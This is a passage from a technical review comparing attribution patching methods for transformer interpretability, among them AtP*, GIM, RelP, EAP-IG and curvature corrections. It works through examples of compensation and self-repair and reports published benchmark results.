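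Two further tests averaged over many prompt pairs. One used 120 IOI pairs built from six names, and the other used 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an" before a noun.

They measured the total number of forward passes each method needs for verified recall. The method ranks all components, and the researcher then patches them in that order until the K components with the largest true effects have all been found. The total includes the passes spent on the ranking. If nine of the true top ten are among the first 20 candidates but the last is at position 5,000, finding all ten takes about 5,000 passes. A single false negative can therefore greatly increase the total, while false positives have little effect on it.

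The comparison included several methods that use no gradients. The simplest one patches components in random order. Another, called Blocks, patches fixed groups of components together and then searches inside the groups with the largest effects. Ordinary attribution patching clearly beat all of these, and AtP* improved on it. On the random text, where no neat circuit connects the two prompts, both attribution methods did only somewhat worse than on the designed pairs.

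For attention in Pythia-12B on the factual prompt, most of the improvement came from the query-key fix. Among the neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. But its extra backward passes have to be run upfront, so AtP* looks worse than the query-key fix alone when there are no cancelled components to find. The few remaining false negatives added much more to the compute needed to find every top component than to the compute needed to find 90% of them.

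### The direct-effect ratio of the recovered neurons

To check whether cancellation explained the neurons that GradDrop recovered, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A high ratio means later layers undo most of the direct effect. The three most prominent cases, all in Pythia-12B on the factual prompt, had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect and 0 among all neurons, since a neuron before the last token position has no direct effect.

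The ratio doesn't show whether the direct and total effects of the first two neurons have the same sign. If they do, later layers offset 81% and 92% of the direct effects, and the estimates would be zero if the gradient overstated this compensation by only 23% and 9%. If the signs are opposite, later layers overcorrected, and the estimates would be zero if the gradient understated the compensation by 16% and 8%.

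The third neuron has no direct effect, so its false negative can't come from cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Two indirect paths may have cancelled each other, which GradDrop can also expose if the paths go through different layers. The ratios support the explanation for two neurons on one prompt, but don't show how often compensated components have this problem.

### Averaging over many prompts

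GradDrop helped less when the score was an average over many prompt pairs. The direct and indirect estimates cancel only on some pairs, so a component with a near-zero estimate on one pair usually has a larger one on others. In the example above, if nine pairs gave estimates of the correct size, 0.32, and a tenth gave 0.03, the average would still be 0.29.

Averaging over prompts does less to remove the error from saturation if a head attends almost entirely to the same kind of token on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend the query-key fix without GradDrop for attention heads and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident that gradients work at all for whole layers or groups of layers, and suggest activation patching for those.

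Averaging also affects the true values. A few components in the experiments responded only to a particular name. Such a component can be essential on one prompt but have a small average effect over all 120.

### A bound on what the ranking missed

Even with both corrections, the ranking can still miss important components, and patching every component to check would lose the speed advantage of attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets of components and use the results to bound how large a missed effect could be.

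Each component enters a subset independently with a small probability p, which was 0.01 or 0.03 in their tests. They patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric. After many such runs, they compare the average change for subsets that contain a given component with the average for subsets that don't. If effects simply add up, the difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's own total effect. Every run provides information about all components.

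Interactions such as self-repair add a small bias. In a model where components interact only in pairs, the bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions. In the opening example, removing the head lowers the metric by 2 because a backup restores 3 of the 5 units lost. Removing the backup alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the metric by 5, so their interaction is −3. With p at 0.01, this shifts the estimate for the head by −0.03.

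To get the bound, the researcher sets aside the top candidates from AtP* (1,024 in the published example) and tests every other component. Suppose one of these has an estimated effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. Assuming roughly normal errors, its true effect is below 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01, or about 0.043, with 99% confidence. The bound for all the remaining components is the largest of these limits. The authors use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of subsets to have different variances. If the measurements are skewed, they advise a bootstrap test, which resamples the data.

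In one test on a single prompt pair, the bound revealed the largest false negative fairly early. In a test over many pairs, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept tightening with more samples. The method is especially efficient over many pairs because each run can use a different pair, whereas verifying one candidate exactly takes a run on every pair.

The bound applies to total effects. If a component's direct effect of 5 is fully compensated, its total effect is zero, so the procedure can't count it as missed.

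### Ranks and effect sizes

The same restriction applies to the whole study, which took the total effect as the true value and tested how components were ranked, not the sizes of their effects. GradDrop's scores are especially unlikely to match the true effect sizes, because they mix direct and indirect paths in proportions that depend on the number of layers. The evidence also comes from one model family and five sets of prompts, since measuring the true effect of every component takes a lot of compute.

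Zhang and colleagues later compared methods by the size of their errors. In three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, they ranked the neurons by either ordinary attribution patching or AtP* with GradDrop. They then measured the effects of the top-ranked neurons exactly and kept the ordinary gradient estimate for the rest. The table gives the total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects.

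| Task | No exact measurements | AtP ranking, top neurons measured | AtP* ranking, top neurons measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.474% | 1.292% | 1.286% |
| Factual completion | 1.828% | 1.725% | 1.721% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.404% | 0.909% | 0.898% |

GradDrop's ranking reduced the error by about a hundredth of a percentage point at most, and it added between 0.85 and 1.4 seconds per layer to running times of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop for a slightly different job, recovering important components that the ordinary ranking misses, and recovering two or three neurons among 14,336 barely changes a sum over all of them. But the ordinary ranking with exact checks also found nearly all of the ten largest effects on these tasks, so GradDrop had few important misses to correct. The comparison used only neurons, so it provides no evidence about the query-key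 fix.

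## Changing the backward pass to remove compensation

AtP* still estimates the total effect of one component at a time. Edin and colleagues object that this hides attention scores that matter jointly. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the rules of the backward pass so that compensation no longer lowers a component's score.

### Compensation inside one softmax

Suppose a head attends equally to two words that carry the same information and ignores a third, so its attention weights are [0.5, 0.5, 0]. For simplicity, let the values be single numbers, [1, 1, 0]. The head's output is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.

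Removing a position's score sets its weight to zero, and the softmax shares out the lost weight among the remaining positions:

| Scores removed | New weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either score changes nothing, because the other position supplies the same value. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

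The gradient is zero for the same reason. For the score at position j, it is

slope = wⱼ · (gⱼ − ḡ)

where wⱼ is the attention weight, gⱼ is the slope of the metric with respect to that weight, and ḡ is the average of these slopes over all positions, weighted by attention. Raising one score takes weight away from the other positions, so it helps only if its own position is better than the average. If the metric is the head's output, the first two positions have a g of 1 and the average is also 1, so both scores have a slope of zero.

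Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that if every position with a weight above some small threshold has the same g, the slope for each of those positions is at most proportional to the threshold. In a real head, the values of g are only similar, so the gradient is small but not zero.

Activation patching on one score also gives zero, so attribution patching has estimated the total effect correctly. If this is a failure, the cause is changing one score at a time, and approximating activation patching more accurately can't fix it. An earlier component that affects the key at only one of the two positions would therefore look unimportant under either method.

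### A higher temperature in the backward pass

GIM's first modification changes how the gradient passes through the softmax. A softmax can divide its scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into weights, and a higher temperature makes the weights more even. GIM runs the model normally, then recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 for the backward pass only, so the model's output doesn't change.

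A more realistic version of the example has scores of (4, 4, 0). The weights are about (0.495, 0.495, 0.009), and with the same values the head outputs 0.991. The slope for the first score is 0.495 × 0.009, or about 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the scores become (2, 2, 0) and the weights (0.468, 0.468, 0.063), so the slope rises to about 0.030. The third position, which has a different value, now has enough weight to stop the terms from cancelling.

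Suppose a patch lowers one or both of the large scores from 4 to 0:

| Scores lowered | True change in output | Ordinary gradient estimate | Estimate at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.009 | −0.018 | −0.119 |
| First and second | −0.324 | −0.036 | −0.237 |

(The exact derivative of a softmax at temperature 2 has an extra factor of ½. Including it would halve the last column.)

The higher temperature gives a much better estimate for the two scores together but a much worse one for the first score alone, which it overstates by a factor of about 14. GIM therefore estimates a joint effect, and its values for individual components no longer estimate what activation patching would find. The GIM paper defends this choice with analogies about shared responsibility, but it also lists as a limitation the assumption that a perturbation affects all the interacting scores.

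Some patches, such as a change to the head's query, can lower both scores at once. Activation patching on the query would then measure the full −0.324, while the ordinary gradient estimate would be −0.036. Here the error does come from linearisation, and the query-key fix in AtP* would give the right answer for the head's output without changing the temperature.

Edin and colleagues developed the technique by trial, and chose the temperature of 2 from results for Gemma-2 2B on two datasets rather than deriving it. Other combinations of model and dataset had their own best values, and very high temperatures made the scores less accurate. In the example, a temperature of 3 would already make the estimate for both scores too large, at −0.41.

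The change also affects positions that a head barely attends to. If a quiet backup head gives a name a weight of 0.01 and another position the remaining 0.99, the product of the two weights is 0.0099. At a temperature of 2, the product is 0.083, about eight times as large. The estimate could then include some of the backup head's compensation, which would lower the score of the component that head backs up, even if the change removes compensation in another head.

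### Freezing the normalisation

The second modification treats the divisor σ in every normalisation layer as a constant during the backward pass, so the score excludes the effect of rescaling. Nanda suggested doing this for attribution patching on whole residual streams.

In the earlier example with the vector (6, 8), freezing the length changes the estimate from −0.192 to −0.30, which is the direct effect. The total effect was −0.249, so the error shrinks only from 0.057 to 0.051, and the estimate now overstates the effect instead of understating it. Freezing removes this form of compensation from the estimate whether or not the gradient had estimated it correctly.

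Later attention heads and MLP layers can still respond in the frozen backward pass, so the result is an estimate that omits one type of indirect effect, not the direct effect in a full model.

### Dividing the gradient at products

The third modification, which Edin and colleagues call gradient normalisation, corrects a different error, double counting in attention scores. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both can depend on the same input. In their example, the input is X = 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the linear estimate is 3 × 120 = 360. The gradient counts the change once through the query and again through the key. Dividing the gradient by 2 gives the correct estimate of 180.

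Division by 2 is exact here only because the patch sets X to zero. If the patch moved X from 3 to 2, the score would fall by 100, from 180 to 80. The ordinary estimate would be 120 and the halved one 60. Halving also fails when only one factor changes. If the query goes to zero and the key stays at 15, the ordinary gradient correctly gives 180 and the halved one gives 90. The paper acknowledges that dividing by 2 is coarse.

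GIM applies the division to the product of queries and keys, the product of attention weights and values, and MLP layers that multiply two versions of their input. By default, the method's Python package multiplies value gradients by 0.5 and query and key gradients by 0.25, according to its PyPI page, *gim explain*. The factor of 0.25 is consistent with halving the gradient at each of two products, attention weights with values and then queries with keys. This smaller factor partly offsets the higher temperature. In the example with scores (4, 4, 0), the temperature multiplied the slope by 6.6, and a factor of 0.25 would reduce that gain to about 1.65.

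### How GIM performed

To check that attention self-repair occurs in real models, Edin and colleagues ranked attention weights by gⱼwⱼ and kept the attention patterns that contained at least one weight in the top 1%. They counted a pattern as self-repairing if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the standard deviation of g across those positions was below a tenth of its mean. They found such patterns in every model they examined. When they ablated two or three of the scores together, the gradients at the higher temperature were closer to the joint effect than either the ordinary gradients or the sum of the scores' individual effects.

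The paper's largest set of tests used GIM and other methods to score input tokens instead of internal components. The tests covered seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on six datasets, with tasks such as checking facts, answering yes-or-no questions and detecting hate speech. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's prediction weakens when the experimenter removes the highest-scoring tokens. Sufficiency measures how much it weakens when only those tokens remain. GIM did better than ordinary gradients and integrated gradients (which average over several points) in nearly every test. AttnLRP, an earlier method with its own backward rules, beat GIM in several. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, AttnLRP's comprehensiveness was 0.61 and GIM's was 0.51.

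Most of the improvement came from the two modifications that have nothing to do with the softmax. The authors published results for GIM at several temperatures, and at a temperature of 1 the softmax gradient is the ordinary one. Averaging their comprehensiveness figures over four of the datasets (FEVER, SciFact, Movie and Twitter) gives:

| Model | Ordinary gradient | GIM at temperature 1 | GIM at temperature 2 |
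|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The temperature change made little difference in most models and did harm in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, mainly because of FEVER, where comprehensiveness fell from 0.62 to 0.51. The authors noticed that this model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others', but couldn't establish that this was the cause. (The temperature results need some care. Three datasets have exactly the same ten scores at 1.5 and 2.5, though the scores at 2 differ, which looks like a copying error.)

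The effect of each modification also depends on the others. Freezing only the normalisation raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.50 for Llama-3.2 1B on the question-answering dataset BoolQ, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.18 for Qwen-2.5 3B on hate speech. Using all three modifications raised the Qwen score to 0.63. Nobody has explained why they work so much better together.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that GIM scores tokens better because it handles self-repair. A higher temperature changes the backward pass in other ways, any of which could produce the gain. The measures also remove many tokens at once, so they suit a method that estimates joint effects. A good score on them is weak evidence that GIM can estimate the total effect of a single head.

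The paper then applies the same measures one layer at a time inside three of the models, replacing internal representations with their layer average. It compares GIM with EAP, EAP-IG and the query-key fix from AtP*. GIM did clearly better in the early layers, while EAP-IG had a slight advantage in the middle and late ones. The paper suggests this is because models use attention mostly in early layers and most of GIM's changes concern attention. All of the methods got worse near the top of the model, though the range of possible scores may differ between layers.

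To find circuits, GIM uses the EAP formula with its own modified gradients. On the *MIB* benchmark, it scored best on how much task performance circuits of different sizes retain. On a second measure, the gap between the circuits' performance and the full model's (lower is better), GIM averaged 0.07, the same as the better version of EAP-IG and barely ahead of plain EAP at 0.08. With Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, GIM did much worse than plain EAP, at 0.21 against 0.09.

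The authors consider the second measure flawed because it penalises a method for correctly identifying components that work against the answer. For example, a circuit without the copy-suppressing heads may outperform the full model, which raises its score on the first measure and worsens it on the second. But that circuit lacks some of the components that produce compensation, so for studying compensation, the first measure is a poor guide to whether a method has found the whole mechanism.

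### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) also replace the gradient, but they evaluate the result against activation patching on single components. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output. RelP needs no more passes than ordinary attribution patching.

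RelP's rules for a transformer partly resemble GIM's. RelP holds the normalisation's divisor constant and halves the signal where a gated MLP layer multiplies two inputs. It holds the attention weights constant, which removes the softmax from the backward pass. It also changes the slope of each neuron's activation function. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies the input x by a factor Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1, and RelP treats this factor as constant.

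At x = 1, GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, but RelP uses 0.84 as the slope. If a patch takes the input down to 0, the output falls by 0.84, so RelP is exact and the gradient overestimates the change. If the patch takes the input up to 2, the output rises by 1.11, and the gradient is much closer than RelP. Like GIM's division by 2, RelP's rule is better suited to removing an input than to swapping between two prompts.

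Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the names swapped, using eight models from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. They correlated each method's estimates with activation patching results for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were also large for the residual stream, but smaller for attention outputs. In GPT-2 small, the improvement was most visible in the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where Nanda had found the gradient unreliable.

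These correlations compare the estimates with the total effect, even though RelP leaves out compensation through normalisation and changing attention weights. The modified rules must therefore remove more error than they add for MLP layers and the residual stream. These figures don't isolate the contribution of any one rule. Like the correlation for Llama-3.1-70B, they also don't measure whether the estimates are the right size. One very bad estimate for the first MLP layer might account for much of the 0.006.

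Treating attention weights as constant in the backward pass has a serious drawback for circuits like the one for IOI. The S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers' attention, so if that attention is fixed, they get no gradient through it, and neither do the Duplicate Token heads behind them. The backup Name Movers and copy-suppressing heads also respond by shifting their attention. The rule therefore removes their compensation, but it can't do so without also blocking the gradient through the Name Movers' attention. Edin and colleagues object to constant attention weights because they discard information that may be crucial, and the smaller gains for attention outputs are at least consistent with that objection.

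Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into more interpretable parts. RelP's circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, and finding them took much less compute. Circuits with similar performance can still differ, as Li and Subramani found when they compared RelP and EAP-IG circuits and saw little overlap.

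### Models without LayerNorm

Freezing σ changes only the backward pass, so the normalisation still rescales the stream during actual patching. Baroni and colleagues instead produced versions of every GPT-2 model without LayerNorm. These were only slightly less accurate than the originals, and the loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only 0.03.

In these models, direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect, and there is no final rescaling that could compensate. If normalisation were the main reason gradient estimates go wrong, attribution patching should also become noticeably more accurate, but Baroni and colleagues found no significant improvement.

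This result fits the evidence that freezing the normalisation alone gives inconsistent gains in GIM, and it makes the other rules a more likely source of RelP's large improvement on GPT-2. Without LayerNorm, attention and the neurons' activation functions are still nonlinear, and later components can still compensate. The comparison is limited because a model without LayerNorm is a slightly different network and may use its remaining components differently. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed divisor would by itself repair attribution patching.

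## Averaging gradients along the patch and adding curvature

Unlike GIM and RelP, which change what the backward pass computes, other methods leave it unchanged and collect more information about the patch. Some average the slope at several points along the patch instead of using only the slope at the start. Others measure how fast the slope is changing at the start and extrapolate along a curve instead of a straight line.

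### The average slope gives the total effect

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's prediction. The same idea works for an internal component. Suppose its activation moves in a straight line from a to a′ while everything after it recomputes. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a) · (average of ∇F along the line)

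The left-hand side is the total effect. The equation holds however nonlinear the later layers are, as long as the metric has no jumps.

In the earlier example with three responders, the direct effect is −1 and the total effect is −0.2. With the threshold responder, the slope of the metric is 1 over the first half of the patch and −0.6 over the second half. The average slope is 0.2, and multiplying it by the change of −1 gives the total effect of −0.2. With the quadratic responder, the slope falls steadily from 1 to −0.6, so the average is again 0.2.

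A computer can average only finitely many slopes. With five evenly spaced points that include the start but not the end (a = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2), the estimate is −0.36 for both responders. With 25 points, it is −0.232. Averaging therefore recovers the contribution of a backup that is inactive at the start, as long as enough points lie beyond its threshold.

Averaging takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own line. With S points per line and N components, it takes S × N forward and backward passes. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and ten points, that is 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates at about 25 GPU-days for one task. Activation patching gives the same quantity exactly with one forward pass per head, so averaging along one component's line is useful for understanding the error but not for saving compute.

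### Moving the whole prompt at once

EAP-IG, the method that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, makes averaging affordable by moving everything together. It blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, runs the model on the blend and takes the gradient at every edge. It does this for m different blends and averages the gradients:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂(input of v) on blend k

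Blend k is a weighted average of the clean and corrupted embeddings, with weight k/m on the clean ones, so the last blend is the clean prompt. With m = 1, the method is plain EAP. The usual choice is m = 5, which takes about five times as long as EAP, however many edges the model has.

Moving the whole prompt changes every component, so the average is no longer the total effect of patching one component. For example, two heads, A and B, might work in parallel, with outputs a and b that are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In one model the answer requires both heads, so the metric is ab, while in another either head is enough, so the metric is a + b − ab.

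| Estimate of the effect of patching A | Both heads needed | Either head enough |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient in the clean run | −1 | 0 |
| Average slope, moving A alone | −1 | 0 |
| Average slope, moving A and B together | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Using more points does not change the last row. When both heads move, each receives half of the joint effect of −1. If either head alone is enough, B fails along with A and can't compensate, so A gets credit that activation patching does not give it. EAP-IG therefore removes some compensation from the scores, much as GIM does.

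This doesn't mean that EAP-IG finds silent backups, because B in the example is fully active on the clean prompt. In the earlier ranking test, EAP-IG was worse than plain attribution patching at finding the documented IOI backups.

Blending also makes KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is generally not zero on a blend.

Marks and colleagues, who search for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, choose the points differently. They interpolate the outputs of components instead of the embeddings, one layer at a time, so the computation required grows with the depth of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that this slower version produced circuits of about the same quality. Averaging only the clean and corrupted gradients is much simpler and also did well, with EAP-IG beating it on only one of six tasks.

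Averaging the slopes at the two ends gives the exact effect when the slope changes linearly along the patch, because the trapezium rule is exact for a straight line. For the quadratic responder, this average is exactly 0.2. The threshold responder also gives 0.2, but only because its threshold lies halfway. If the responder were max(0, 0.8 − a), the total effect would still be −0.2, but the two slopes would be 1 and 0, and the estimate would be −0.5.

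### More faithful circuits, similar errors

The main test of EAP-IG measured the faithfulness of its circuits, which is how much of the behaviour remains when researchers corrupt every edge outside the circuit. A score of 0 means the metric is as low as on the corrupted prompt, and a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

A circuit can overlap heavily with a published circuit, which is what Syed and colleagues measured, and still have low faithfulness. In GPT-2 small, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the heads in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

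*Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small:

- On Greater-Than, EAP-IG's circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's at small sizes. On naming the country for a given capital, the gap was at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the task can't do without. This is the layer where Nanda had already found the gradient unreliable.
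- On naming the category that a word belongs to, EAP's circuit had recovered only half of the behaviour at 2,000 edges, when EAP-IG with KL divergence had recovered all of it. Exact patching also did worse than EAP-IG here, which made the authors suspect that EAP-IG was leaving out components that work against the answer.
- On IOI, exact patching soon passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. The gap appeared with the logit difference as the metric but not with KL divergence.

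EAP-IG's estimates of edge effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. The difference between the two methods' errors was much smaller than the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges better. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50 edges.

A few crucial edges can decide whether a circuit works, so this is enough to explain the more faithful circuits. It also explains why a few points are enough. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the true average, but EAP-IG's circuits hardly changed with more than three. The EAP-IG paper suggests that accurate averaging may not matter much for finding circuits, or that clean and corrupted prompts are close together.

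More recent results are mixed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared methods on six combinations of model and task from the *MIB* benchmark. EAP-IG's circuits retained more of the task performance than EAP's in all six. On the benchmark's other measure, the gap between the circuits and the full model, EAP-IG did better than EAP in GPT-2 and Qwen but worse on all three tasks in Gemma-2-2B.

High faithfulness can also require a very large circuit. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, applied EAP-IG to a copy of GPT-2 small with some extra training. On IOI, 1,000 edges recovered 87% of the behaviour, but reaching 95% took 16,000, about half of the model's edges. A circuit of only 32 edges did worse than corrupting everything. Elimadi thinks this happens because a ranking by absolute score includes edges that work against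 the answer.

### A path chosen by the model

A straight line between two prompts may run mostly through regions where the metric is flat. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the line with a path that depends on the model. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a path that starts at the clean embeddings and moves in steps of fixed length. Each step goes in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted prompt. The score is still the activation difference multiplied by the average gradient, now taken along this path.

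The published results favour the new path, though not everywhere. With about 98% of the edges removed, the circuits' faithfulness was:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 78.6% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 97.1% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Gender bias | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 78.1% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

EAP's 97.1% on subject-verb agreement is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, where it failed completely on that task at a similar circuit size. Faithfulness depends heavily on the details of the test, so percentages from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

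Elimadi tried EAP-GP on IOI in GPT-2 small and got much worse circuits than with EAP-IG. However, the test used Elimadi's own implementation, with one shared path for all edges, and Elimadi could not rule out a bug. Estimates of running time also differ. Seth and colleagues say that EAP-GP takes about twice as long as EAP-IG with the same number of steps, whereas Elimadi cites the original work as saying it takes about five times as long per step.

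Seth and colleagues include all three methods in their toolkit and recommend EAP-IG as the default. Researchers still compare new methods against this family. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their method, which needs no corrupted prompts, matches or beats the family on twelve tasks.

### Adding curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies* returns to single components and to the total effect. It keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion. With δ for the change a′ − a,

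total effect = ∇F(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate, so the other two are its error. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope in one coordinate changes as another coordinate moves. The product δᵀHδ combines the entries into one number, the curvature of the metric in the direction of the patch.

A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, so its Hessian has 4,096 entries. Nobody needs to compute them all, because the correction requires only the product Hδ, the Hessian-vector product:

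1. Compute the gradient as usual, but keep the record of the computation that produced it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ.
4. Multiply by δ again, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

The curvature correction works well for compensation by the final normalisation. In the earlier example, the stream (6, 8) lost 3 from its first coordinate. The total effect was −0.249, but attribution patching gave −0.192 because it overestimated the rescaling. Adding the curvature term of −0.052 gives −0.244, which removes almost all of the error.

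The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L₃ limits how fast the curvature can vary along the patch. Halving the patch cuts this bound to an eighth. For a large patch, however, the curvature correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose a head gives a position an attention weight of 0.9 and a patch lowers the score there by 6. The weight falls by 0.88. The gradient alone gives an estimate of 0.54, and adding curvature raises it to 1.84, which is impossible because the weight cannot fall by more than 0.9.

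The paper's multi-step version avoids this by splitting the patch into K equal steps and computing a new slope and a new curvature at the start of each:

estimate = Σₖ [∇F(aₖ) · δ/K + ½ (δ/K)ᵀH(aₖ)(δ/K)]

Here aₖ = a + kδ/K, and k runs from 0 to K − 1. In the attention example, three steps give an estimated fall of 0.94, close to the true 0.88. The bound on the remainder shrinks as 1/K², so five steps make it 25 times smaller.

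### Large gains on IOI, small ones on factual recall

The authors tested the correction on models from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, using the log probability of the correct token as the metric. For IOI they swapped names. For Greater-Than and factual recall they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

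| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature step | Five steps | Averaging ten slopes per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

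On IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, five steps remove more than four-fifths of the error. In Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubles the error, which the paper attributes to patches too large for a single expansion. On factual recall, nothing reduces the error much.

The results on factual recall in Pythia-410M are puzzling. The method in the last column moves each head along its own line. With enough points, it must give the exact total effect, so the paper treats it as the limit of achievable accuracy. If the slope changes steadily along the patch, ten points should remove about 90% of the error, but they removed about 7%. Very abrupt responses could slow the improvement, or the estimates and the patching experiments may not have measured quite the same intervention. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

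The error for IOI in Pythia-410M has a similar floor. Increasing the number of averaged slopes from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%, when it should have fallen. The claim that the five-step method beats integrated gradients with less than a third of the compute is based on the 35-slope result. With ten slopes and equal compute, integrated gradients had slightly lower error, but the difference was not statistically significant. At this level of compute, the five-step method did better on two of nine tasks and tied on the other seven.

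Integrated Hessians, an older method for measuring interactions between inputs, also uses second derivatives but did worse than the five-step method on all nine tasks. Integrated Hessians gives the curvature term an effective weight of a quarter, rather than the half it has in the Taylor expansion.

The correction matters for rankings mostly near the cut-off. One step left the overall rank correlation on IOI in GPT-2 unchanged at 0.57, but it placed all 20 of the most important heads in the top 20, whereas attribution patching had placed 19 there. Attribution patching had also underestimated the effect of head 4.11 by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised that estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, still only about half of the true effect of 0.765, and moved the head from rank 27 to rank 12.

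The five-step method's circuits also scored better than those from EAP and EAP-IG on both *MIB* measures in five of the six settings above. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where the method's circuits retained less performance than EAP-IG's and had a wider gap to the full model than EAP's.

### A score for unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. The paper's reliability score compares it with the original estimate:

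R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |AtP estimate|

Despite the score's name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. At R = 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate itself and could cancel it completely. The authors use this score in a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix, in which the researcher runs attribution patching on every component, flags those with R above a threshold such as 0.3, and corrects only those. Head 4.11 has a score of 1.32, so the procedure flags it.

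In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Given one bad estimate and one acceptable one, the score ranked the bad one higher 70% of the time. The paper also reports values above 97% after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. A researcher can identify the smallest patches in advance, but not the smallest true effects.

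The three responders show which errors the score can't detect. The true effect is −0.2 in every row:

| Responder | Attribution patching | One curvature step | Five steps | Average of five slopes | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Quadratic | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.36 | 0.8 |
| Threshold | −1 | −1 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |

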